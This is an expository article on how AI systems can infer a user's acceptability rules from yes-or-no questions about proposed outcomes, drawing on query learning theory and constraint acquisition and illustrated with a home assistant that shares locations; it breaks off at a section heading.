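# Learning the rules an AI system should follow by asking users whether proposed outcomes are acceptable

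## What a question about a proposed outcome asks, and what is learned from it

A normative specification is a set of rules that sorts possible outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An AI system that acts for people needs something like this, whether it books travel, tidies a kitchen or passes on personal information. Engineers can write the rules, or a program can infer them from what people do. A system can also describe an outcome it might bring about, ask a person whether it would be acceptable, and adjust its rules to fit the answer. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from which information, have studied questions of this form since the 1980s. Researchers in constraint solving, robotics, machine ethics, social choice and language modelling have since used them for their own purposes.

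The system asks users about outcomes because judging a single case is usually easier than writing a rule. To write a rule, a user has to foresee every situation in which it will apply, think of the exceptions, and express the result in terms a machine can process. For example, "Never tell my employer where I am" may sound right to the man who writes it. But if he were injured on a building site and his employer was trying to direct the ambulance, he would accept the message that his rule forbids.

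Programmers have the same difficulty. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, the Yale computer scientist Dana Angluin (1988) describes a debugging system by Shapiro that asks a programmer questions about a faulty program they wrote, such as whether 3 is a member of the list that contains 1 and 2. The programmer can answer at once despite having got the program wrong, and the system uses a series of such answers to locate the faulty statement. In constraint programming, a user states the conditions that a timetable or delivery plan must meet, and a solver searches for a plan that meets them. Most people who need a timetable lack the expertise to state the conditions, and Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, treat this as a major bottleneck to wider use of the method. They work on a remedy in which the system shows the user a finished plan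 and asks whether it is a solution.

A system could learn from users' behaviour without asking them questions, but a record of behaviour consists mostly of outcomes that somebody chose. It contains few of the outcomes that users would reject and none of the situations that have yet to arise. If a household has never sent anyone's location to an employer, its members may object to doing so, or no employer may ever have asked. The system can find out whether they object by asking them before it sends anything.

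### A home assistant and six features

Suppose that a home assistant can send a household member's location to someone who asks for it, and that one adult in the household, the user, answers the assistant's questions. The assistant describes each request by six features, any of which may be present:

- the asker is an employer
- the person has not agreed
- the person is a minor
- it is night
- there is no emergency
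- the message includes the exact address

The features are worded negatively so that each should count only against sending, and a prohibition then has to mention only the features that are present. This is a simplification, because in an emergency a user may want the ambulance crew to have the exact address and think a vaguer message worse.

People's views about sharing their location do take roughly this form. Benisch, Kelley and colleagues (2010) tracked 27 people for three weeks and asked them when, where and with whom they would have been comfortable sharing their location. The answers depended on the time of day, the day of the week and the place, among other things. The study supports treating the hour as a feature, but it is not evidence that these six features are the right ones, and they do not include the day of the week.

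A case is a proposed outcome, described in enough detail for a person to judge it. If each case is described by six features that are either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 cases. The user's acceptable set contains the cases she would accept, and the target rules are those that would reproduce her verdicts on all 64. This definition requires only that she would give a settled verdict on each case if asked. She need not have the rules in mind in any form.

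The system starts from candidate rules, the sets of rules that it considers possible before it asks anything. After each answer it keeps the candidates that agree with every answer so far, and what is left at any point is the version space. In symbols, let H be the collection of candidates, and let h(x) be the verdict of candidate h on case x. If the user has given the answers a₁, …, aₙ on the cases x₁, …, xₙ, then the version space is

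V = { h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

We can see the version space shrink under the simplest assumption about the user, that she holds exactly one prohibition, of the form "do not send the location when all of these features are present". A prohibition may name any combination of the six features except the empty one, so there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 candidates. Suppose the employer of the user's adult sister asks at night where the sister is. The sister has not agreed to share her location, there is an emergency, and the message would name only the district. The assistant describes this case to the user and asks whether sending the message would be acceptable.

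The features present here are employer, no agreement and night. A candidate forbids the message if every feature it names is among these three. Seven candidates do: three name one feature, three name two, and one names all three. If the user answers yes, those seven are wrong and 56 remain, each naming at least one absent feature. If she answers no, only the seven remain. Her answer therefore removes either a ninth or eight ninths of the candidates.

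Real users probably hold several prohibitions at once, in which case a yes and a no also give different kinds of information. Systems in constraint acquisition, the branch of constraint solving in which Tsouros and colleagues work, keep a list of the individual constraints that might be among the user's rules, here the 63 prohibitions. A yes removes every prohibition that the case would have broken, since the user accepted the case anyway. A no removes none, because it shows only that at least one of the seven is among her rules, and the system has to ask further questions to find out which.

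The list also defines when learning is finished. According to Tsouros and colleagues, the system has converged when its learned constraints agree with all the answers and every other set of constraints from the list that agrees with the answers allows exactly the same solutions. The questions can therefore establish which outcomes are acceptable, but they cannot settle the wording of the rules when differently worded sets allow the same outcomes.

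All of this assumes that the target is among the candidates. Angluin states this assumption explicitly, requiring the description language to contain at least one expression for the thing to be learned, and she calls the choice of language crucial to success. In the location example, the assumption could fail if the user would let an employer know where her sister is on a Tuesday night but not on a Saturday night, which the findings on the day of the week make quite plausible. The six features describe both requests identically, so every candidate gives them the same verdict, and no number of questions will produce rules that match the user's.

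### Membership queries and equivalence queries

Angluin's 1987 and 1988 papers gave questions of this sort the form that learning theory still uses. In her model, a learner can get information about an unknown set only by asking a teacher certain types of query. In a membership query, the learner presents one element and asks whether it belongs to the set. The teacher answers yes or no, which is one bit of information. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole set and asks whether it is the unknown one. The teacher answers yes, or answers no and gives a counterexample, which is an element that belongs to only one of the two sets. "Is this case acceptable?" is a membership query about the acceptable set, and "Are these the right rules?" is an equivalence query.

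Her illustration comes from poker. The unknown set consists of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents two particular hands, say a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the teacher answers no. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can show that this is wrong with either of two kinds of counterexample. One is a case that fits the description but in which the first hand loses, such as the twos against the jacks. The other is a case that doesn't fit but in which the first hand wins, such as when neither hand contains a pair and the first hand's highest card is a queen while the second's is a jack. A proposed set of rules for the home assistant can fail in the same two ways, by forbidding a message that the user would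 accept or by allowing one that she would reject.

The teacher in this model answers every question correctly. When several counterexamples exist, the teacher may return any of them, and a method counts as successful only if it works with whichever one it gets. Angluin calls a teacher who answers both types of query a "minimally adequate teacher". Her 1987 algorithm can learn any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time and then accepts or rejects it, from such a teacher. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. No method can learn every finite automaton efficiently from membership queries alone, and Angluin showed in 1990 that equivalence queries alone are not enough either.

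Ordinary users can seldom confirm that a proposed set of rules is correct, because they would have to agree with how it classifies every case. A patient person could check the 64 cases that six yes-or-no features produce, but thirty features produce more than a billion. The only shortcut is to compare the proposed rules with rules the user already knows, but the procedure is meant for people who cannot state their rules. Angluin concedes that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer such questions, called equivalence queries, correctly.

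When a user is asked whether a proposed rule is correct, the difficulty is mostly with the answer yes. To object, the user only has to name a case that the rule gets wrong, and users can judge individual cases. A user who can't think of such a case will probably say yes, and may be mistaken. Complaints are therefore useful even from people who could never certify a set of rules. Angluin interprets Shapiro's debugger this way, treating the eventual discovery of a wrong result as essentially an answer to an equivalence query.

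Her substitute for the missing yes is a random test. The system draws cases at random, in proportion to how often they come up, and obtains a verdict on each. If a verdict contradicts the proposed rules, that case serves as the counterexample. If none does, the system proceeds as though the teacher had said yes. To replace the i-th equivalence query it draws

qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

cases, rounded up, where ε is the share of wrong verdicts that one is willing to tolerate and δ the risk that one accepts of ending up with more. The reasoning is short. Rules that go wrong on a share ε of the cases or more survive q independent draws with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^q. With the number of draws above, this is at most δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second and so on, and all these risks together stay below δ. If both ε and δ are 5 per cent, the first test takes 74 cases.

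That is a lot of questions to ask a household. The guarantee also weights cases by how often they occur. Requests about a minor, at night, in an emergency might make up one in a thousand, and rules that are wrong about every one of them would nearly always pass the test. Errors this rare matter here because rules about emergencies are meant for rare cases, though in many learning tasks they would hardly matter. A system that relies on random tests may need to include such cases deliberately, but its guarantee would then no longer describe ordinary use.

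### Verdicts and preferences

Much research on learning what people want relies on asking them to compare options. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) study a system that presents two objects and asks which one the user prefers. It learns a conditional preference network, a compact description of tastes in which the preferred value of one attribute may depend on the values of others, as when someone wants white wine with fish and red with meat. Alanazi and colleagues call these comparisons "membership queries" and also find them easier to put to users than equivalence queries. The term is correct because the unknown set can consist of pairs in which the first object is preferred to the second, just as Angluin's consists of pairs of poker hands. Here, "membership query" means only a question about whether one case is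 acceptable.

Asking a user which of two outcomes she prefers supports different conclusions from asking whether each is acceptable, although the mathematics of querying may be the same. Suppose that she would rather have the assistant send an employer the name of the district than the exact address. This preference is consistent with her finding both messages acceptable, only the one with the district, or neither. An assistant that knew all her preferences between messages could therefore pick her favourite and still not know whether to send it. If she is instead asked about each message separately and accepts both, the assistant learns that both are permissible but not which she would like better.

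Adding "send nothing" to a comparison between messages does not show which messages a user finds acceptable, because she can prefer silence to a message she considers acceptable. For example, she may wish that her sister's employer would stop asking and prefer that the assistant send nothing, but still find the message acceptable because her sister agreed to it. A system that treated only preferred outcomes as acceptable would forbid many outcomes that people tolerate but would not have chosen, and it would permit outcomes that a user likes but considers wrong.

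A system that learns its rules from users' verdicts must first choose the form of those rules, because the form determines which candidate rules exist and how many questions it takes to tell them apart. It must then choose cases to ask about and describe them so that a person can judge them. Once answers arrive, it must decide how much weight to give each one, because users make mistakes and change their minds. When an answer contradicts the rules learned so far, the system must work out what to revise. An outcome can also concern people other than the user who answers the questions. For example, a message that gives someone's location concerns that person, and perhaps a parent or an employer too. These people are unlikely to find exactly the same outcomes acceptable, so someone has to decide whose verdict the assistant follows when they disagree.

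## How the form of the rules fixes the number of questions

Before the home assistant can ask anything, its designers have to decide what kinds of rules it may learn. The permitted forms make up its rule language. In the example so far, the language allowed only a single prohibition naming some of the six features. The language determines which rules are candidates, and the number of candidates sets a minimum number of questions.

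The minimum comes from counting. One yes-or-no question has two possible answers, two questions have four possible sequences of answers, and q questions have 2^q. The assistant may choose each question after hearing the earlier answers, but the same answers always lead it to the same next question. If two candidates would produce the same sequence, the assistant cannot tell them apart. Each of N different candidates therefore needs a sequence of its own, which gives

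2^q ≥ N, or q ≥ log₂ N.

Sixty-four candidates need at least six questions, and a sixty-fifth would raise the minimum to seven.

If the designers put no restriction on the rules, the minimum number of questions is impractically large. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to sort the 64 cases into acceptable and unacceptable, and a system that considers them all needs at least 64 questions, one for each case, because the answer about one case gives no information about the others. The numbers grow even faster when an outcome is a collection of things. *Learning and Verifying Quantified Boolean Queries by Example* (Abouzied, Angluin and colleagues, 2013) studies database searches that a program learns by asking which results the user wanted, and illustrates the problem with boxes of chocolates. Three yes-or-no properties (dark, filled, from Madagascar) give 8 kinds of chocolate, and so 2⁸ = 256 kinds of box.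 There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, ways to divide the boxes into wanted and unwanted, and finding the right one takes at least 256 questions.

### Six questions or sixty-three

A restricted rule language can greatly reduce the number of questions. The 63 single prohibitions from before, plus the one that names no features (never send the location), make 64 candidates. The assistant can identify the right one with exactly six questions.

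It starts from the case in which all six features are present, which every candidate forbids. It then removes the features one at a time and asks about each resulting case. If the user accepts the case, the assistant restores the feature it has just removed. If she still rejects it, the feature stays out. Suppose that her rule is "do not send when an employer asks, the person has not agreed and there is no emergency":

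| Change to the case | Her verdict | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than an employer asks | Acceptable | Restores "employer" |
| The person has agreed | Acceptable | Restores "has not agreed" |
| The person is an adult | Unacceptable | Leaves out "minor" |
| It is day | Unacceptable | Leaves out "night" |
| There is an emergency | Acceptable | Restores "no emergency" |
| The message names only the district | Unacceptable | Leaves out "exact address" |

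The three remaining features make up her rule. The method works because the assistant always keeps a case that she rejects, so the case contains every feature in her rule. Removing a feature can make the case acceptable only if that feature is in her rule.

Now suppose that the user rejects exactly one of the 64 cases. There are again 64 candidates, one for each case she might reject, so the counting argument again gives a minimum of six questions. But each case she accepts rules out only one candidate. To prove that no method can avoid this, Angluin imagined an answerer who has not yet decided which case to reject. This answerer accepts every case the assistant asks about until only one candidate remains. All the replies are consistent with that last candidate, and the assistant needs 63 questions to reach it. If all 64 candidates are equally likely, the assistant needs about 32 questions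 on average. With thirty features, the first language would require 30 questions and this one more than a billion in the worst case.

Both lists contain 64 candidates, but the questions divide them differently. Half of the prohibitions name "employer", so the first question in the table removes 32 candidates whatever the answer. In the second list, every question separates one candidate from the other 63. If the candidates are equally likely, the first question yields one bit of information for the prohibitions and about 0.12 bits for the single rejected case.

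Few users reject exactly one case, but the same difficulty arises if the first language is extended slightly so that a prohibition may also name absent features, as in "do not send when an employer asks by day". Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, count 3⁶ = 729 such rules for six features, since each feature must be present, must be absent, or doesn't matter. From general bounds, they can conclude only that learning the rule takes between 10 and 64 questions. By Angluin's argument, the worst case is at least 63 questions, because 64 of the 729 rules each single out one case. The home assistant needed fewer questions only because each of its features counts against sending.

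### Examples from a teacher who knows the rule

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how hard candidates are to tell apart by imagining a helpful teacher. The teacher knows the target rules and chooses which cases to show, each with its correct verdict. The teaching dimension of a list of candidates is the number of cases the teacher needs for the candidate that is hardest to teach:

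TD(H) = the maximum, over all h in H, of the size of the smallest set of labelled cases that only h fits.

In the worst case, a system that asks questions needs at least as many questions as a teacher needs examples, because the questions that identify a rule, together with their answers, would also teach it. For the 64 prohibitions, the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a teacher needs in the worst case, is six. The rule that names all six features is among the hardest to teach, since the teacher must show, for each feature, that removing it makes the message acceptable. The assistant's six questions therefore match the number of examples an ideal teacher would need.

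Someone who knows the rule can sometimes teach it with far fewer examples than a system would need questions to find it. Cakmak and Thomaz note that seven well-chosen examples are enough to teach any of the 729 rules, while a system needs 63 or more questions to find one. They propose that people and learning systems both choose examples, so that a person can offer an informative one instead of waiting for the system to come across it.

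For the list in which the user rejects one case, the teaching dimension is 1, because the teacher only has to show that case. Goldman and Kearns show that adding a single candidate, under which the user accepts everything, raises the teaching dimension to 64, because the teacher must then show every case to prove that none is rejected. The teaching dimension alone therefore cannot explain why the search takes 63 questions.

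*A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension* credits Hegedüs with a broader measure, the extended teaching dimension, which characterises what a system can learn from membership queries. For every conceivable pattern of verdicts, including patterns that no candidate would produce, there is a smallest number of cases whose verdicts leave at most one candidate. The extended teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers. It is six for the prohibitions and 63 for the single rejected case, where the pattern that requires the most cases is "acceptable" every time.

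A system can't rely on fewer questions than this, because the answers might follow the worst pattern, but it never needs more than log₂ N times as many. To stay within that limit, it finds the verdict that most remaining candidates give on each case, then asks about the cases that would settle this majority pattern. Either some answer contradicts the majority and removes at least half the candidates, or every answer agrees with it and at most one candidate is left.

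### What more expressive languages cost

A single prohibition takes few questions to learn, but it describes most people poorly. Suppose the user has two: no location to an employer without the person's agreement, and no minor's exact address to anyone. If the assistant assumes she has only one and asks its six questions, it removes "employer" from the case first. She still rejects the case because the message would give a minor's exact address, so the assistant leaves "employer" out of the rule. The same happens with "has not agreed". The assistant ends with only the rule about minors, which fits all six answers, and it will go on to send adults' locations to their employers without their agreement.

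To learn several prohibitions, the assistant needs complaints as well as verdicts. When a user points to a message that she rejects but the current rules allow, the assistant can remove features from it until it reaches a new prohibition. Angluin shows that learning m prohibitions over n features takes at most mn membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries. The complaint has to include the case, because a system told only that its rules are wrong may need 32,767 questions to learn sixteen prohibitions over thirty features.

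Some norms require something instead of forbidding it, such as "if the person is a minor, a parent must get a copy of the message". Horn rules can express these norms because a Horn rule requires one condition to hold whenever certain others do. They can also express prohibitions, which make an outcome unacceptable whenever certain conditions hold, whatever else is true. *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) gives a method that learns m Horn rules over n features with a number of equivalence queries proportional to mn and a number of membership queries proportional to m²n. The method needs both kinds of query to stay efficient.

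Removing features one at a time, which worked for prohibitions, can fail here. One of their examples carries over to the assistant if we reword two features positively, as "the person has agreed" and "there is an emergency". Suppose that the user has two rules:

- If an employer asks, the person must have agreed.
- If an employer asks and the message includes the exact address, there must be an emergency.

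She rejects a message that gives an employer the exact address when the person has agreed but there is no emergency. The message breaks the second rule. To simplify the case, the assistant removes the agreement. She still rejects it, because it now breaks both rules. Removing the employer makes the case acceptable, so the assistant puts the employer back. It then removes the exact address, and she rejects the message because the person has not agreed. The assistant has found the first rule instead of the second. Each time it receives the original complaint, it will repeat these steps and find the first rule again.

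The method of Angluin and colleagues avoids this loop by keeping a list of rejected cases and comparing them. When a new one arrives, the method forms cases that contain only the features the new one shares with an earlier one. If the user rejects such a case and it has fewer features than the earlier one, it replaces the earlier one on the list. Two cases that break the same rule both meet its conditions and both lack what it requires, so a case with only their shared features breaks that rule too. The rule language can't be extended much further. If a rule may end in a choice between two requirements ("then the person must have agreed or a parent must get a copy"), learning becomes as hard as it is for general logical formulas, for which no efficient method was known.

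Alanazi and colleagues show what a system can learn about conditional preference networks from membership queries alone. Each query compares two outcomes that differ in only one feature. The researchers expect users to find it easier to choose between two laptops that differ in one feature than between two that each have a nice feature the other lacks. Six yes-or-no features give 192 such pairs. If the user's preference about each feature is independent of the others, six comparisons are enough. If it may depend on one other feature, the teaching dimension, which is a lower bound on the number of queries needed in the worst case, is between 12 and 17, so the worst case takes at least 12. If it may depend on any number of other features, as long as the dependencies form no cycle, the worst case takes all 192.

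Their methods come close to these minimums without any equivalence queries. But comparisons alone cannot match earlier work by Koriche and Zanuttini, which used both comparisons and equivalence queries and needed a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

With thirty features and, where the language allows several rules, three of them, the worst cases look like this:

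| Rule language | Something it can express | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One prohibition, present features only | Not to an employer without agreement | 30 |
| One prohibition, present or absent features | Not to an employer by day | More than a billion |
| Several prohibitions, present features only | Also no minor's exact address | Up to 90, and 4 equivalence queries |
| Horn rules | For a minor, a copy to a parent | On the order of 270, and 90 equivalence queries |
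| Preference network, independent features | The district rather than the address | 30 comparisons |
| Preference network, any dependence without circles | The district, except in an emergency | About 16 billion comparisons |

Designers can also use temporal formulas, which state the order in which things must happen, such as asking the sister before answering her employer. A linear threshold instead gives each feature a weight and forbids the message if the total is too high. If weights may be negative, a threshold can forbid any one of the 64 cases and allow the rest, so learning it from verdicts alone also takes at least 63 questions in the worst case.

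### Rules that lie outside the language

The easiest way to reduce the number of questions is to narrow the language in which rules are written, but the narrower language may not be able to express the user's rule. Abouzied and colleagues show both effects for searches with conditions such as "every filled chocolate is sugar-free". Some searches over n properties take 2ⁿ − 1 questions to learn if a property may appear in two conditions, but a number proportional to n log n is enough if each property may appear only once. However, a shopper could easily want every filled chocolate and every chocolate with nuts to be sugar-free, and the narrower language cannot express this because "sugar-free" would have to appear twice.

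When the rule language cannot express the user's rules, the system can look for the best approximation, and the language then affects which mistakes it makes. A result in the Horn paper implies that if a set of Horn rules allows two cases, it also allows the case containing only the features they share. For example, a user might let an employer have a person's location if the person has agreed or a parent gets a copy. She accepts a message with only the agreement and a message with only the copy. Any Horn rules that allow both will also allow a message with neither, which she rejects.

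The Horn envelope of her rules is the strictest set of Horn rules that still allows everything she accepts. It may also allow messages she would reject, which for private information is a worse mistake than forbidding messages she would accept. The goal in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) is to learn such approximations. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023), language models answer the questions, and their verdicts need not follow Horn rules either. A counterexample there can be a case that the model rejects and the envelope allows, so the method must handle rejections that its final rules will not reproduce.

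The language can also fail because it lacks a feature, such as the day of the week. The user might accept an employer's request on a Tuesday night and reject one on a Saturday night that matches it on all six features. Her answers are honest and consistent, but the assistant has recorded a yes and a no for the same case. No candidate can agree with both, so the version space is empty.

The assistant cannot tell from these records whether she made a mistake, changed her mind or noticed something that its features leave out. Asking again may mislead it further. If it repeats the question the following Tuesday, she will say yes, and Saturday's answer will look like the mistake.

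Adding a feature for the weekend would remove the contradiction and double the number of cases to 128. How many more questions the assistant then needs depends on what else the rule language allows. If the assistant is learning a single prohibition that can name only present features, it needs seven questions instead of six. If the prohibition may also name absent features, it needs at least 127 in the worst case instead of 63.

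## Finding which rule a rejected case breaks

The assistant can find one prohibition that a rejected message breaks by removing features from the message, but it then has to wait for another complaint before it can look for another one. Researchers in constraint acquisition wanted to find all of a user's rules from yes-or-no answers, without relying on complaints, so they asked about incomplete cases.

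A partial query fixes some details of a case and leaves the others open, as in "An employer asks, and the person has not agreed. Is that acceptable so far?" *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2021) defines a yes to mean that the fixed details break none of the user's rules by themselves, even if no way of filling in the rest would be acceptable. Suppose three exams must all take place at different times and there are only two time slots. A plan that gives the first two exams a slot each is acceptable so far, although no slot is left for the third. If a yes also meant that the plan could be completed, users might have to work out the whole timetable before answering.

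### How QuAcq narrows down a rejection

QuAcq introduced partial queries in 2013, and Bessiere and colleagues describe a revised version, QuAcq2. The first version could not handle two constraints if all the details in one also appeared in the other, and it sometimes asked questions whose answers it could have worked out. QuAcq2 proceeds as follows:

1. The system lists every constraint that might be one of the user's rules.
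2. It looks for a case that satisfies all the constraints it has learned and violates at least one that is still undecided. If there is no such case, it has finished.
3. If the user accepts the case, the system deletes every undecided constraint that the case violates.
4. If she rejects it, the system asks about parts of the case until it knows which details one of the broken constraints concerns.
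5. If several constraints on the list concern those details, the system asks about other values of the same details to tell them apart. It adds the right constraint to the learned rules and returns to step 2.

To ask fewer questions in step 4, the system first asks the user about only half of the case's details. If she rejects them, those details are enough to break a constraint, so the system ignores the other half. If she accepts them, the broken constraint must involve at least one detail from the other half. The system then adds details from that half until she rejects the case again, and searches in the same way for the constraint's other details.

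Step 5 matters most when details have more than two values. Suppose a planner rejects a timetable because two exams are both in slot 3. Her constraint might be that the first exam must come earlier, that it must come later, or that the two must be at different times. The system asks whether she would accept the first exam in slot 3 and the second in slot 5. If she says yes, the constraint can't be that the first exam must come later. If she also accepts the first in slot 5 and the second in slot 3, the only remaining possibility is that the exams must be at different times.

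### An assistant that has to find two prohibitions

Suppose that the user of the home assistant has two prohibitions: no location to an employer if the person has not agreed, and no minor's location at night. The assistant's list contains every prohibition that names one or two of the six features, which makes 6 + 15 = 21. In step 2 it picks a case that violates as many undecided prohibitions as possible. These are all its questions, where "other asker" means anyone but an employer:

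| | Details in the question | Acceptable so far? | Prohibitions still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer, no agreement, minor, night, no emergency, exact address | No | 21 |
| 2 | Employer, no agreement, minor | No | 21 |
| 3 | Employer, no agreement | No | 21 |
| 4 | Employer | Yes | 20 |
| 5 | No agreement | Yes | 18 |
| 6 | Other asker, no agreement, minor, night, no emergency, exact address | No | 18 |
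| 7 | Other asker, no agreement, minor | Yes | 16 |
| 8 | Other asker, no agreement, minor, night, no emergency | No | 16 |
| 9 | Other asker, no agreement, minor, night | No | 16 |
| 10 | Night | Yes | 15 |
| 11 | Other asker, no agreement, night | Yes | 13 |
| 12 | Employer, agreement, minor, day, no emergency, exact address | Yes | 5 |
| 13 | Other asker, no agreement, adult, night, no emergency, exact address | Yes | 1 |
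| 14 | Employer, agreement, adult, night, no emergency, exact address | Yes | 0 |

The answers to questions 2 and 3 show that the user rejected the case because of the employer and the missing agreement. The answers to questions 4 and 5 show that neither is enough alone to cause a rejection, so the assistant adds a rule prohibiting the two together. It doesn't combine them in later cases, because the user would certainly reject such a case and the assistant would learn nothing.

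The user rejects another case in question 6. She then accepts the details in question 7 and rejects those in question 9, which differ only in the hour, so the rule being broken must involve night. But she does not object to night alone, or to night without agreement. The prohibition on minors at night is the only undecided one that can still explain her answer to question 9, so the assistant adds it without asking about it further. It uses the last three questions to rule out everything else on the list.

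That inference can fail if the user's rule is not on the list. Suppose the user's only rule is that the assistant must not give a location to an employer without agreement, unless there is an emergency. This rule names three features, and no prohibition on the list expresses it. If the assistant follows the same steps, it finds that "no emergency" is involved, rules out its combination with "employer", and settles on "no location without agreement, unless there is an emergency". Because it has deleted every other explanation, it never asks about that combination by itself, and none of its later cases will contain it. The assistant would then refuse to tell a friend where the sister is, although the user would have allowed it.

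The original QuAcq sometimes reached a state in which no rules from the list fitted the answers, which at least revealed that something was wrong. QuAcq2 assumes that the list is complete and always returns some set of rules. A longer list is more likely to include the rules needed, but it takes more questions to narrow down. Allowing up to three features per prohibition would lengthen the list from 21 prohibitions to 41. With thirty features, the list has 465 prohibitions of up to two features, 4,525 of up to three, and more than a billion if there is no limit.

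### How many questions the search takes

Bessiere and colleagues prove that finding the details of one broken constraint takes at most

2 · s · log₂ k

questions, where s is the number of details in the constraint and k the number in the rejected case. For a two-feature prohibition and thirty features, that is about 20. Step 5 adds a number of questions that depends on which relations the list allows, but not on how many features there are. Each yes deletes at least one constraint, so there can't be more yeses than constraints on the list. If there are n features, m constraints to learn and b constraints on the list, the total therefore grows no faster than

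m · log n + b,

provided that each constraint concerns only a limited number of details. With complete cases alone, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n. For constraints that say only that two values are equal, different or in a certain order, QuAcq2 comes within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method could do.

In tests, QuAcq2 needed fewer questions than there were constraints on its list, but still many. It took 179 questions to learn a logic puzzle (396 constraints on the list), 1,168 to learn how to assign radio frequencies without interference (12,250), and 6,942 to learn the rules of sudoku (19,440). A typical sudoku question showed about 21 of the 81 cells. In jigsaw sudoku, where irregular shapes replace the square boxes, the number of questions fell from 6,880 to 1,715 when the system started with the rules for rows and columns.

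Users could also wait too long for the next question. In its basic form, QuAcq2 found the right rules for sudoku but then ran past a one-hour limit while looking for another question or a proof that none was left. Bessiere and colleagues solved this by letting it ask a shorter partial query whenever the search for a larger one took more than a second.

A later system, MultiAcq, looks for all the constraints that a rejected case breaks, while QuAcq looks for only one. However, the number of questions MultiAcq needs per constraint grows in proportion to the size of the case. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) combines the two systems in MQuAcq, which also finds all the broken constraints but needs only a logarithmic number of questions for each.

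Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, then reversed the order of work. Their method, GrowAcq, learns the constraints among a few variables first and adds one variable at a time. They also added a guide that counts how often each kind of constraint has turned out to be real and uses this to choose cases. They ran both with MQuAcq-2, a successor of MQuAcq:

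| Method | Jigsaw sudoku | Murder puzzle | Job-shop schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAcq-2 on the whole problem | 6,458 | 370 | 590 |
| GrowAcq | 5,863 | 357 | 786 |
| GrowAcq with the guide | 3,963 | 250 | 776 |

GrowAcq does worse on the job-shop problem because few of the problem's variables constrain one another, so it asks many questions about small groups that contain no rule. But it shortens the waits. On a larger job-shop problem with more than half a million constraints on the list, it raised the number of questions from 5,456 to 7,015 but cut the longest wait from an hour and a half to three seconds.

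In a follow-up, Tsouros and colleagues replaced the counts with a classifier that learns from the constraints already confirmed or deleted to predict which of the others are real. For instance, it can learn that the confirmed constraints all link cells in the same row. The best classifier cut the number of questions by up to 72 per cent compared with unguided GrowAcq. It made almost no difference on randomly generated constraints, because there was no pattern to find. Even if the largest reduction applied to jigsaw sudoku, more than 1,600 questions would remain. Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues write in *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) that people cannot reliably answer thousands of queries, and few households would put up with hundreds.

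### Asking for reasons and general rules

A user who can say why she rejects a case saves the system most of this work. The matchmaker agent, an early system that Tsouros and Stergiou describe, asked users to name a constraint that the case violated. Bessiere and colleagues note that QuAcq2 can use such explanations too. If the user points to the details that are wrong, QuAcq2 skips step 4, and if she names the constraint, it skips step 5 as well. In the location example, the assistant would need six questions instead of 14 if the user named the prohibition each time she rejected a case.

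Naming one broken rule is easier than listing them all, but people may give a reason that is too broad. If a user rejects a message sharing a girl's location at night "because she's a minor", an assistant that took this reason literally would stop sharing minors' locations during the day too.

With a language model, users can explain in ordinary words why they rejected a case. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMACQ, a system by Mechqrane and colleagues in which a language model extracts the violated constraint from the user's explanation. According to the paper, LLMACQ needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than QuAcq2. It also needs no list of constraints, because it collects forbidden combinations as it goes, which would avoid the problem with three-feature rules.

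Balafas and colleagues' system starts by guessing rules from a few solutions that the user has already accepted. These guesses can rest on coincidence. If two solved sudokus both happen to have no repeated numbers along the diagonal, the system may take this for a rule. It therefore gives each guess a probability, asks the user about a case that would break it, and adjusts the probability according to the answer. When a guess fails, the system checks whether it holds for a smaller group of variables. An assistant that studied a household's past messages could make the same mistake. If nobody had ever asked for a location at night, it might conclude that the household forbids such requests.

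Two other kinds of question ask the user about a rule instead of a case. In a generalization query, the system asks whether a constraint it has learned holds for everything of the same type. For example, after learning that an employer needs the person's agreement, the assistant might ask whether landlords, insurers and all other organisations need it too. In a recommendation query, the system uses the constraints it has learned to predict another, then asks whether that is one of the user's rules. One yes can replace many questions about cases, but according to Tsouros and Stergiou, both kinds of query demand more expertise from the user. A yes is also hard to trust, as it is for an equivalence query, though the problem is smaller.

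### One wrong answer

Because QuAcq relies on few answers, a single wrong one can do serious damage. If the user accepted the case in question 1 by mistake, the assistant would delete all 21 prohibitions, since the case violates every one, and would stop there with no rules. Tsouros and colleagues assumed in 2023 that users answer every query correctly, because no interactive method could yet handle wrong answers.

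Belmecheri and colleagues address the problem because they replace the user with a neural network, which sometimes errs. They warn that one wrong verdict can make methods like QuAcq fail. Their method, FastCA, tests the listed constraints one at a time, each in a partial case that contains only the details it concerns. In the location example, it would need up to 21 questions, but a mistaken yes would delete one prohibition instead of 21. If that prohibition was one of the user's rules, she would still lose it. FastCA needs far more questions than QuAcq on large problems. This matters little when a neural network answers them, but it makes FastCA impractical for most people.

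### Whether people can judge an incomplete case

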